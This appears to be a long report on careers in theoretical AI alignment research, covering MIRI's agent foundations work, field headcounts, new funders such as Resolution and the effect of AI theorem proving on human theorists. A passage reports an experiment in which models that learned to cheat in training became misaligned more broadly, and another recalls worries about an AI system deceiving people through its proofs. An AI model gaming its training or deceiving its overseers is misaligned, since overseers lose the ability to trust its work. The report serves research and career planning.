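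The answers show little agreement on how to train theorists. One person recommended the PIBBSS fellowship. Another suggested thinking through the problem of AI from scratch, talking to other physicists, and looking at the existing field as an anthropologist would look at aliens. Several people defended MATS as a good place to argue about priorities, even if the project itself turned out to be useless. A critic replied that MATS would use up motivation and hope, and that its participants come out worrying about their next grant application and which organisation to apply to. The critic thought the student might do more good with $30,000 a year and time to think.

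The person from MATS disagreed about the value of mentors but accepted part of the criticism, and wanted to find a way for some participants to explore for one or two years without the pressure of a six-month grant.

aysja, another commenter, doubted that a physics postdoc's abilities were the important ones. aysja's list included good judgment without outside guidance, the ability to invent concepts, and above all a willingness to stay confused. Darwin and Einstein both went for years without publishable results on their main question. That may well be what the work requires, but it leaves funders in a difficult position, as someone pointed out underneath. A theorist who will succeed in ten years and one who never will can look the same after three.

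### Theory outside MIRI

A researcher whom MIRI had once supported complained under Wentworth's post that when MIRI gave up, many people concluded that all similar research was doomed. The researcher was grateful to MIRI and credited it with important progress, but thought this conclusion was wrong because some of the problems were specific to MIRI. These included an echo chamber, poor organisation and too little attention to existing research, which the researcher attributed to hubris.

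Natural abstractions and singular learning theory, in particular, draw little on the agenda MIRI dropped, and neither needs an agent that acts on proofs. The natural abstractions hypothesis, which Wentworth works on, is that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds will arrive at similar ones. Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Researchers use it to study how a network changes during training.

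Natural abstractions would help with Soares's diamond problem. If an AI's concept of diamond has a recognisable form, people might be able to find it inside the system and aim the system at it. Soares was delighted that the plan addressed the problem he cared about, though he doubted the hypothesis and thought it covered only the first step.

Researchers can partly check the hypothesis on existing models, which they could never do with Löb's theorem. If it is true, separately trained networks should represent things in similar ways. One of Wentworth's readers, who was usually critical of agent foundations, made an exception for his work because of an experiment in which this similarity held up even on data unlike the training data. Another reader said that this was the easy part. Even if today's models share concepts and the mathematics is right, this reader argued, a far more advanced system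 might not use those concepts consistently enough for anyone to steer it with them. This is again the question of whether findings carry over to more advanced systems, but here it counts against a theory.

Soares himself gave a good reason not to read too much into MIRI's record, which is that hardly anyone had tried. In 2022 he estimated that three to six people were doing research like Garrabrant's and Kosoy's. He expected that group to need a century, at the pace of the previous decade, to understand minds well enough to align them. That is 300 to 600 person-years, which fifty people could complete in six to twelve years if effort simply added up and the newcomers were as good as the first few. Soares didn't make this calculation himself, and he hoped instead that one person out of fifty might find a lead that opened up the whole problem. He also wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing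 a hundred fairly independent agendas, he would start to think the odds were good, even if he expected each agenda to fail.

Two years later he stopped sponsoring the few theorists he had. No part of his 2022 argument had proved false, except perhaps the assumption that there was still time.

Little of this is positive evidence for the newer theories. They have avoided MIRI's failure mainly because they are different and more recent, and Dewey's critics said the same about the approach he preferred to HRAD. ARC's programme is in a better position because a failure there should become apparent much sooner.

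### Advice from someone who doesn't urge anyone to try

In November 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), one of the five researchers behind logical induction, gave frank advice on such a career in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He had been trying to solve these problems for about a decade, but he writes of working on them, "I don't especially think you should try to do that." He thinks stopping people from building general AI matters more, and that raising human intelligence would be a better investment. He adds that anyone who mainly wants a job should find another guide.

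He first warns those who still want to try that the most important problems are hard to explain to others, so people who choose them get less funding, fewer positions, fewer mentors and fewer collaborators. He suggests doing some more conventional work alongside, and always keeping a way out. "You may not be cut out for this research," he writes. "That's ok." He would much rather people decide against the work because of these drawbacks than take a job close to the problem and convince themselves they are solving it.

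He advises inventing a complete design for a safe and useful AI, then working out the fundamental reason it can't succeed. He thinks beginners should do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He recommends whole designs because with a single component it is too easy to move the difficulty somewhere else without noticing. For reading, he suggests Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment and not much else. He thinks nobody has yet stated the problems properly, so readers can't look them up.

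This is a good exercise, and it partly answers the complaint that theorists get no feedback, since a theorist can find a flaw in a design on paper the same day. The rest of the advice suits very few people, because a beginner who follows it has to doubt nearly everything the field believes without a supervisor to say which doubts are silly.

A reader asked what would count as real alignment research, given what experimenters had been finding. In one experiment, for example, models that learned in an environment full of chances to cheat became misaligned more generally, unless the training presented cheating as a good thing to do. Experiments like this provoke problems early, as Yudkowsky had said researchers might. Benson-Tilsen, one of the more committed theorists, replied that it barely made sense to call this alignment research, but that some of it was good and made the risks clearer to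 other people. Benson-Tilsen added that really good work of this kind was arguably "significantly more important than actual alignment research", because it could help to slow AI development.

He compared the whole effort to getting to the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. He likened most current research to drawing better sketches of the moon by eye, and some interpretability to learning to grind stone, which could one day lead to lenses and telescopes. He likened agent foundations to mathematicians "screwing around", which belongs in a healthy society and will eventually produce the calculus a rocket engineer needs, but takes an extremely long time. He imagined that some approach nobody has thought of might solve alignment within 50 years. He wasn't sure Demski or Wentworth would disagree with him about how slow agent foundations is.

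Fifty years is far longer than the nine that MIRI's staff expected in 2023. Given those figures, his advice makes sense mainly for someone who hopes for a long halt in AI development or thinks the forecasts are badly wrong.

### One more theorist or one more experimenter

A rough formula shows how these disagreements affect a single career:

value of one more theorist = chance the theory applies × chance it matures in time × one person's share of the progress

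The inputs to this estimate are invented. Suppose the theory has a 10% chance of applying to the systems companies build. This is well below the 25% that Dewey gave HRAD in 2017, when it still seemed possible that advanced AI would look nothing like a neural network. Suppose also that the theory has a 10% chance of maturing in time, and that 50 theorists share the progress equally, so each accounts for 2%. The product of the three is 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000.

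For an experimenter, the first number becomes the chance that findings carry over to much more capable systems. If that chance is 50%, the chance of finishing in time is 60%, and 1,000 people share the progress, the product is 3 in 10,000, which puts the experimenter slightly ahead of the theorist. In the table, one or two numbers change at a time.

| Change to the invented numbers | Theorist (in 10,000) | Experimenter (in 10,000) |
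|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| Theory has a 30% chance of maturing in time, not 10% | 6 | 3 |
| Theory has a 2% chance of maturing in time | 0.4 | 3 |
| Findings have a 10% chance of carrying over, not 50% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Both: theory 2% in time, findings 10% carrying over | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 200 theorists, not 50 | 0.5 | 3 |
| This person would do half as much as a typical experimenter | 2 | 1.5 |

Because the formula only multiplies, changing any of the numbers by a little more than half would reverse the order, so it matters how far each could reasonably move. People can count theorists and experimenters fairly well. The chance of maturing in time and the chance of carrying over are much less certain, and thoughtful people disagree about each by a factor of ten or more. Raising the chance of maturing in time to 30% puts the theorist well ahead, and so does lowering the chance of carrying over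 to 10%. The fifth row is close to the view of MIRI's leaders. If neither kind of research is likely to work, the choice between them hardly matters, and policy starts to look better than both.

The formula overstates the value of both careers by giving everyone an equal share. An extra experimenter on a popular topic may only do work slightly sooner than someone else would have. An extra theorist may add nothing if the theory needs 300 years of work and people have time for only 200. The formula also leaves out harm, such as when safety experiments help companies build more powerful systems.

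Soares and Yudkowsky disagree with their critics mostly about facts. They dispute whether AI far beyond human ability is a few years away, and whether methods that work on present models will work on it. Self-knowledge doesn't help answer either question. Time will settle the first. The second is harder to settle, because the decisive test comes only when people are already relying on the answer.

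The last row of the table is about personal fit, such as whether a mathematician would write good experimental code, enjoy breaking five of their own designs in a row, or tolerate three years with nothing to show. Fit has little to do with timelines, and a mathematician can learn a good deal about it in a few months. Someone could accept everything in *AGI Ruin* and still be more useful running experiments, or expect findings to carry over well and still be a much better theorist than programmer.

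Advice often mixes the two. Wentworth treats people who choose tractable problems as if they had lost their nerve, but many of them think the findings will carry over. Rogers-Smith made the opposite mistake in 2022 by telling readers to choose mainly by fit, since a person can be well suited to research that will be finished twenty years too late.

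## 2024–2026: Who employs, funds and advises theorists now

Mathematicians who try theory and want to continue will find very few funders for agent foundations. But theory about neural networks suddenly had plenty of funding in 2026, when Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made its largest technical safety grant so far to a new theory group.

### Counting the theorists

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 620 full-time-equivalent staff at organisations doing technical AI safety research in September 2025. Three of these organisations work on agent foundations: Dovetail Research (five people), CORAL (two) and Orthogonal (one). ARC, with four people, is the only organisation in the category "theoretical AI safety research". By comparison, the ten groups that study how neural networks work internally have 122 people in total, and the three that mainly test models have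 100.

When MIRI closed its ten-person team, agent foundations lost more than half of its people on this list. Meanwhile, the rest of the field grew from about 300 technical staff in 2022 to about 600 in 2025.

The interpretability category includes two groups that rely heavily on mathematics, Simplex and Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to neural networks. Counting their ten people as theorists brings the total for theory to 22, still less than 4% of the field.

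The compiler used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated their staff. A university researcher objected in the comments that this counts only people at organisations with an AI safety label and leaves out academics who do the same work without one. It also leaves out people who work alone, as Demski does. The list includes Apart Research twice, with ten people in one row and 40 in the other.

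*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that the group that became Dovetail had between one and ten people. Alex Altair, who runs it, replied that it had averaged about two over the year. If Dovetail still had two people in 2025, agent foundations had five paid researchers instead of eight.

The 2025 edition of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety covers publications from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025. Its theory section lists 65 papers on nine agendas, including the 14 on agent foundations and tiling. Those 65 papers are less than a tenth of the review's 700 to 800 links. The review lists 44 papers on a single technique, sparse coding, which extracts interpretable concepts from a network, and 57 on attempts to provoke bad behaviour in existing models.

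According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the compilers searched preprints for phrases such as "AI alignment", read through the year's posts on the Alignment Forum, and collected everything by about 120 safety researchers. They admit that they mostly find "legible work on legible problems". This probably makes theory look smaller than it is, since a theorist who is still trying to state a problem has nothing their search would find. The review also contains errors. One company listed in it reported that the links to its three papers were right but the titles were made up, apparently by a language model.

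The review also estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model until its answers are acceptable. Most of them are at AI companies. The September count lists only 90 safety staff in total at the four big companies it includes. The two sources differ on whether to count engineers who make commercial chatbots behave better as safety researchers. Under either definition, about 1% of the field's people or less work on agent foundations.

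### MIRI's theorists after MIRI

After MIRI (2024) announced the team's departure in its newsletter, a reader asked how Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and the others were "going to eat". Someone then signed up to give $500 a month through Demski's donation page, the top tier. Other readers told Demski to add tiers at $1,000, $5,000 and $10,000, reasoning that donors couldn't choose a tier that wasn't offered.

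By January 2026 he was in a much better financial position. *Understanding Trust project update* reports that grants and donations had paid for his research in 2025 and would do so in 2026, and that he had some savings beyond that. He was asking for money for 2027 on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects.

Demski's output in 2025 was respectable for one person. The theorem described earlier, on when an agent would choose to rewrite itself, had treated self-modification as a special action that always works as intended. In a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, he assumed instead that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, with a probability that the agent has to estimate. For example, a robot that reaches across a desk might knock out its own power cable. He calls the paper an incremental improvement. He also wrote a blog post every day in November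 and recorded hours of meetings.

Demski's main hope is now Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation*, a theory of concepts. An AI system that learns a great deal may come to describe the world in different terms, and instructions given in the old terms may then lose their meaning. Demski hopes a better theory of concepts will let researchers define agency or alignment in terms that still hold after such a change. He has also written up some ideas about machine learning and found someone who wanted to test them experimentally.

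According to his update, he took on four mentees in spring 2025 through AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers join a researcher's project. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became his co-authors. The group still meets weekly, and outsiders can ask to join. He also planned to mentor at MATS in the summer of 2026. This offers newcomers something close to an apprenticeship in agent foundations, but it depends on one man who has to find new funding for himself every year or two.

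Gretta Duleba, a former MIRI employee, describes in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* how she left communications for theory, while communications was becoming a larger part of MIRI's work. She now studies natural abstractions full-time with John Wentworth, and one of her tasks is to write down the background ideas that he has never properly explained to anyone. When she wrote the post, she had spent much of the year so far filling gaps in her mathematics and was waiting to hear about a grant.

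### Resolution

Resolution, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, is a new option for theorists who want a salary and colleagues. It launched as Sequent in June 2026 but dropped that name two weeks later because a friend's startup already had it, according to co-founder Geoffrey Irving's shortform. Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and brought several of its alignment researchers with him. His co-founder Daniel Murfet had given up a tenured position in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, and much of Timaeus has also joined Resolution.

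Resolution wants to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Eighty would be more than six times the combined staff of ARC and the three agent foundations groups, though some of Resolution's staff will be engineers and administrators.

Its founders think experiments at AI companies are unlikely to give anyone good reason, before a superintelligent system is trained, to believe it will be safe. They want two kinds of theory to provide such reasons. One is a better scientific account of deep learning. Some alignment problems would be easy if researchers could tell from the training data and training process that certain outcomes were impossible.

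The other is an asymptotic guarantee. For debate between AI systems, this would be a proof that, with enough training time and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level. Theorists have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to find one for them. It plans to prove the guarantee under certain assumptions about training, then change real training to match those assumptions as closely as possible.

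The two kinds of theory depend on each other. A proof that honest argument is the best strategy for both debaters is no use if ordinary training never gets them to that strategy, and whether it does is a question about how networks learn.

Agent foundations appears once in Resolution's list of interests, beside mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested players. The founders expect to start with only some of the listed areas, depending on which research directors they can recruit. They also think some of the deeper ideas in agent foundations could improve existing methods for language models. Someone working on Löb's theorem might do well there if they could show what it implies for a language model, but would probably have a hard time studying it for its own sake.

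### From half a million dollars to $160 million

In July 2026, Resolution had a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The first $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Coefficient Giving's head, Alexander Berger, calls it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

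The sum is about 38 times what the same funder gave MIRI in 2016 and 2017 combined. The funder also decided faster. Its first MIRI grant followed the twelve-person review of 2016, while Resolution went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks. The comparison isn't quite fair to either decision, because Irving and Murfet already had strong reputations and Coefficient Giving had much more money to spend than before. Still, six weeks is a short time to evaluate a research programme whose founders say its bets could all fail.

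Dewey's main doubt about HRAD mostly doesn't apply to Resolution or ARC, so the grant doesn't show that Coefficient Giving has adopted MIRI's view. If anything, it suggests that Coefficient Giving was always less opposed to mathematics than MIRI's supporters feared.

Resolution pays well above universities and most nonprofits, but doesn't offer the shares that a leading AI company would. Its jobs are mainly for experienced people, so the largest employer of theorists has little to offer new graduates for now. It doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders admit that this may hurt those researchers, because the group will compete for senior people who might otherwise have taught them. The founders have asked for suggestions, such as postdoc-like positions for young researchers with their own ideas.

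### Grants, universities and small groups

Theorists who already have a university job can apply for grants instead. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AISI set up in July 2025, had raised £27 million when it announced its first awards. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and funded 60 of them. It therefore funded a little over 7% of all applicants and about 60% of those it invited. The average grant was below £450,000, because the organisers kept some of the money for a second round, due to open in summer 2026.

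The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how to design rules that give an AI system reason to behave well. Among other things, they are asking how it matters that developers can choose what a system remembers, which nobody can do with a human employee. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Developers can seldom predict which of many possible solutions ordinary training will reach, and the new method might make that easier.

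Agent foundations isn't among the fields AISI names, though Bergemann and Morris's question would have interested MIRI. Judging by the awards, a theorist's best way to get this funding seems to be to build expertise in another field first, since these professors brought established tools to alignment. A 22-year-old with a new theory of agency would have struggled to compete with them.

OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explains that outside researchers are better placed for many kinds of inquiry, and lists conceptual and theoretical ideas among the things they should explore. This is a sensible division of labour, but it implies that theorists shouldn't expect many jobs at OpenAI.

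LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is building what it calls Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes explanations and another checks them, and the researchers train the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own aims. AISI funded some of this work. The project involves a good deal of theory, but it aims to avoid making an agent, whereas MIRI wanted to understand agents. 80,000 Hours (2026) interviewed Bengio in April and reported critics' worries that the method might be less rigorous in practice than on paper and might arrive too late.

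Groups that work only on agent foundations have stayed tiny. Orthogonal announced itself in 2023 as a European nonprofit for agent foundations and hoped to make significant progress within months or years. It said it would hire more agent foundations researchers if it could afford to, but two years later it still had one person.

| Employer or funder | Places and money | Does it cover agent foundations? |
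|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 40–80 staff planned by mid-2028; up to $160 million | Perhaps, if a research director wants it |
| ARC | Four staff in 2025, and hiring in 2026 | No; it studies trained networks |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project | 60 grants so far; £27 million in all | Not among the fields it names |
| LawZero | Ten staff in 2025; over $200 million promised in 2026 | No |
| Vincent Conitzer's university group | Eight people in 2025 | Partly; it works on alignment among several agents |
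| Dovetail, CORAL and Orthogonal | Eight people in 2025 | Yes |
| Donors on Manifund | Single projects, such as Demski's | Yes |

### What the advisers say

80,000 Hours' list of key organisations for theory is out of date and leaves out Resolution, LawZero and Timaeus. The list of podcast episodes at the end of the page is newer and includes interviews with Irving and Bengio. A mathematician would learn more about current openings from those two interviews than from the page's section on getting a job in theory.

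Some of that section's advice remains useful. It recommends a PhD in an area with some connection to AI safety, such as probability theory applied to AI, or theoretical computer science, and suggests looking for supervisors who publish at COLT and FOCS, leading conferences on learning theory and theoretical computer science. It also warns that most people find self-study hard because they have nobody to structure the work. Independent researchers can at least find company at shared offices that accept them, such as LISA in London and FAR Labs in Berkeley.

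80,000 Hours puts the length of a PhD at four to six years, so a student who starts in autumn 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may come within the next few years. If the founders are right, most of that student's career would come after the arrival of the superintelligence they trained to prepare for.

80,000 Hours says that a PhD student can easily leave if the outlook changes, though that helps only if the research would be useful even half finished. A theorist may have little choice but to do a PhD, because the new employers mostly want people who are already trained, and a PhD is one of the few ways to be paid while learning.

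Student courses give theory less room. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, ends its eight-week course with a session on research and careers. *Week 8* first explains how to run an empirical project by choosing a problem, running the most informative experiments and keeping the cycle short. It then covers alignment agendas and careers. The recommended reading includes John Schulman's guide to machine-learning research and Neel Nanda's advice on writing machine-learning papers. The main piece by a theorist is Paul Christiano's account of his own method.

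This is reasonable for a course that has to serve all its students, since most of the jobs are empirical. But a student who is good at proofs could easily conclude that research means fast experiments, and never learn that a group like Demski's holds a weekly meeting they could join.

### Bengio's appeal

The usual empirical path leads towards the big AI companies. 80,000 Hours names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as probably the three best companies for learning empirical research, but warns that working at a leading AI company carries some risk of doing harm. In October 2026, Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked people who care about safety to leave such companies.

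Bengio writes that he played down the dangers of his own research for years because he loved the work, and changed his mind when ChatGPT came out. He sees the same self-deception in others. He argues that the companies' safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company must win because its rivals would be worse, and he doesn't expect governments to step in soon enough.

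Bengio grants that people inside have information and resources that outsiders lack, and that these are real reasons to stay. This is the strongest objection to his appeal, because somebody has to test unreleased models, and if every careful person leaves, the job will go to people who care less. Bengio is also recruiting. He mentions that Canada and Germany have just promised LawZero more than $200 million and that it needs people like his readers. He was right to disclose this, and it doesn't refute his argument, but by the same standard Christiano's advertisement for ARC shouldn't be dismissed just because he was recruiting.

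Researchers can leave a company and still do empirical work. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains his move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of the companies' systems. METR had about 31 people in 2025, and AISI had about 50 technical staff. According to the September 2025 count, only about one in seven technical safety researchers worked at the four big companies, though the number is far higher if it includes everyone who adjusts the companies' models.

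Theorists lose little by following Bengio's advice, because the companies employ few of them and a proof needs no access to an unreleased model. Resolution chose independence for similar reasons. Its founders want to be free to raise the alarm if they find that alignment is too hard, and they think most safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. But they say some problems are best worked on inside the companies, and they hope to work with them. They expect to need strong security before a company will share its best models with them.

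Grant money for theorists may not be independent of AI companies. Resolution expects a wave of donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all back the Alignment Project. A theorist who refuses to work for these companies could still depend on grants that they or their shareholders funded.

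## 2025–2026: What AI systems that prove theorems change for human theorists

AI companies now prove theorems as well as give grants. In May 2026, an OpenAI language model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On 6 October, it released hundreds of results. Williams counts 706 of them in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson counts 372 on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026).

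On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Four days later, OpenAI released a 111-page preprint arguing that the matrix multiplication exponent, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that a computer has checked part of the proof. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes about a trillion steps with the school method and about a billion with an exponent of 9/4. Many researchers had expected the true figure to be close to 100 million, the number of entries in each matrix.

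AI systems now contribute to some ordinary research papers too. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using links with the smallest possible total length. In *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the researchers disclose that they developed the ideas behind their first two theorems in discussions with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) is about the related problem of choosing a spanning tree so that no link carries too much traffic. Claude found the first algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard, and the researchers simplified both and wrote the paper.

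### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Alpöge says the proof descends from Stepanov's argument, which settled a version of the hypothesis for function fields, number systems that behave like polynomials instead of whole numbers.

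Stepanov's trick was to count points by building a polynomial that has a root repeated many times at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold root at every point, there are at most ten points. Mathematicians detect repeated roots by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so they had no obvious way to use the trick on primes.

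Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints part of the letter in which Alpöge explains how they got around this. Alpöge planned to combine two different ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding full-scale setting. Their substitute for repeated roots was a chain of theta lifts, an operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude then proposed using √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

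His timeline starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the final stage took about six weeks. As late as July, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have done it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. An earlier attempt partly supports him. Anthropic reports that when its staff asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, it failed but produced a different new result about the zeta function and recommended that a human number theorist check the work, which Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman did. But the models improved throughout the year, and Alpöge says his lead over Claude disappeared during the project. His judgment about where to look was probably essential in November 2026, but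 it may not be for the next problem.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it the next day and confirmed it was valid. The written version runs to 250,000 pages, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly. For now, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard is quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

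Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had a similar experience in October. OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked on for most of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and still suspects there is a more natural proof. She also told Aaronson that mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help them check and carry out.

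### How the profession is responding

In the summer of 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that his field should give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining results, checking them and finding each theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". Some researchers already do this. For example, Amir Shpilka had written *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) by the end of October.

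The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers write that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. They feared that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. Under the new rules, each person may be an author on at most five submissions, the submissions and their authors' names are public, and authors must disclose any substantial use of AI.

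Authors must also submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which one of them appears and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, regardless of the paper's technical merits. The organisers had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC lists 1,665, which is above that range despite the limit on submissions.

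The rules have drawbacks for some honest researchers. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the blogger worries that the limit will hurt students whose supervisors write many papers, and that the video will put non-native English speakers at a disadvantage.

A group of theory professors has proposed a similar change to hiring, in guidelines that Fortnow (2026) reprints in *How Will We Judge?* A committee would consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026 but at most three from then on, and would test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them, for example through a blackboard talk. Students who start a PhD in 2027 will have no earlier works, so committees would consider at most three of their papers.

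Having committees judge researchers on three closely read papers would probably suit agent foundations, where people publish little and may spend years on one definition. But the committees would still have to recognise a good paper. MIRI's papers divided expert reviewers in 2016, and its paper on logical induction won its most important admirer only later.

Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, argues in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026) that employers should name the mathematical work they expect to stay valuable and start rewarding it in this year's hiring. In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Guo proposes giving no credit for anything ordinary AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and crediting what is left, such as choosing the problem, reformulating it, creating concepts and organising a theory. This standard is hard to apply because what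 AI can reproduce changes every few months, so a thesis that deserved full credit when a student started it could deserve none by the time it is finished.

University jobs are also scarcer in some places. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) predicts that the strongest theory students will still find good positions, but those just below them may struggle more than in the past. The post urges candidates to discuss AI in both their research and teaching statements, because universities need people to teach their new AI degrees. Theorists who have worked on alignment should find it easier than most to write about AI in these statements.

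### Theorems or concepts

Nobody has measured how these systems affect alignment theory, so their effect on careers can only be inferred. The hopeful view is that faster proofs could let the theory mature in time. MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team because it thought there was too little time. If a theorist can settle a conjecture overnight, much of the century of work that Soares foresaw might fit into a few years, and it now looks reasonable to keep the theory ready for AI to help finish, as one supporter of the team wanted.

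The same speed could also leave a new theorist with little to add. In the invented example used earlier, the theory had a 10% chance of maturing in time, and one more theorist was worth 2 in 10,000. Suppose AI raises that chance to 30%. If people still account for half of the progress, an extra theorist is worth 3 in 10,000. If AI accounts for four-fifths of it, an extra theorist is worth only 1.2 in 10,000. A mathematician would then have less reason to work on the theory, even though it would be three times as likely to mature in time.

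How much work AI systems would leave for people depends on what has been slowing the research down. In its 2020 update, MIRI wrote that progress is often held up because researchers are using "the wrong lenses" for a problem, or because they lack a simple formalism in which to test their intuitions. Proving theorems faster doesn't help much when researchers are looking at a problem the wrong way. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport needed only a few lines to prove their theorem about agents that can rewrite themselves. They were dissatisfied with the setting, not the proof, so an AI system would have saved them little time, perhaps an afternoon.

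AI systems that prove theorems could help far more once researchers have a formalism to test. For any proposed definition, Garrabrant and his colleagues had to work out which of their 17 desired properties followed from it. Today's systems could probably do most of that work within days. Theorists who can quickly find clashes between methods, like the one that led to logical induction, can try many more definitions, including ones that look unpromising.

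The bottleneck Demski identified, confusion about concepts, arises earlier in research, before there is a conjecture to give to a machine. But in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he also wrote that he was interested in using modern AI to speed up safety research, so he evidently didn't think this confusion made such tools useless.

AI systems may supply new concepts as well as proofs. Moshkovitz reported that the Unique Games proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which she didn't recognise as a variant of the codes her field already used. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. AI systems have since solved several problems of that sort.

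In each of these cases, though, there was a precise statement to prove, and a computer could check whether the new idea had worked. Yudkowsky, whose reaction Mowshowitz reprints, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Nobody has a definite test for whether a definition of trust, agency or human values is right. That is the best reason to expect AI to take over proving theorems in agent foundations well before it takes over finding the definitions. But a model might learn to judge definitions as well as an experienced theorist does, without any formal test.

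Soares and Fallenstein had worried in 2014 about handing such problems to a system with reasons to deceive people. Lean removes some of that worry, since a reader can accept a checked proof without trusting its author. But a checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its definitions. Mathematicians have agreed for more than 160 years on what the Riemann hypothesis states, but a theorem that an AI system will keep its goals is only as good as its definition of a goal, and a person has to judge that definition. The person should be even more careful if the same AI system wrote it.

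Proofs that nobody understands are also less useful to alignment than to number theory. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to give people insight and that the AI proofs have not done so. This seems too strict as an account of proof, because the Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not anyone can follow the argument. But MIRI's staff mostly defended their research as a way to make people less confused about agents, and 250,000 pages of proof that nobody has read would not do that.

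Proving theorems quickly with AI could also make it easier to turn away from hard problems, a reflex Wentworth complained about. A theorist with a good model can now produce a new result every day within a formalism that doesn't matter and feel very productive, whereas the slower pace of earlier work gave people time to notice that they were bored.

ARC and Resolution work on questions that are easier to hand over to AI systems. ARC can test its estimation methods against sampling, so a model can propose hundreds of algorithms and a researcher can discard the ones that fail. AI systems that prove theorems will therefore probably speed up theory about neural networks more than they speed up agent foundations. They may also reduce how much another mathematician can contribute to theory about neural networks, unless that mathematician is good at deciding which guarantee would make a real system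 safer.

### The same test for experimenters

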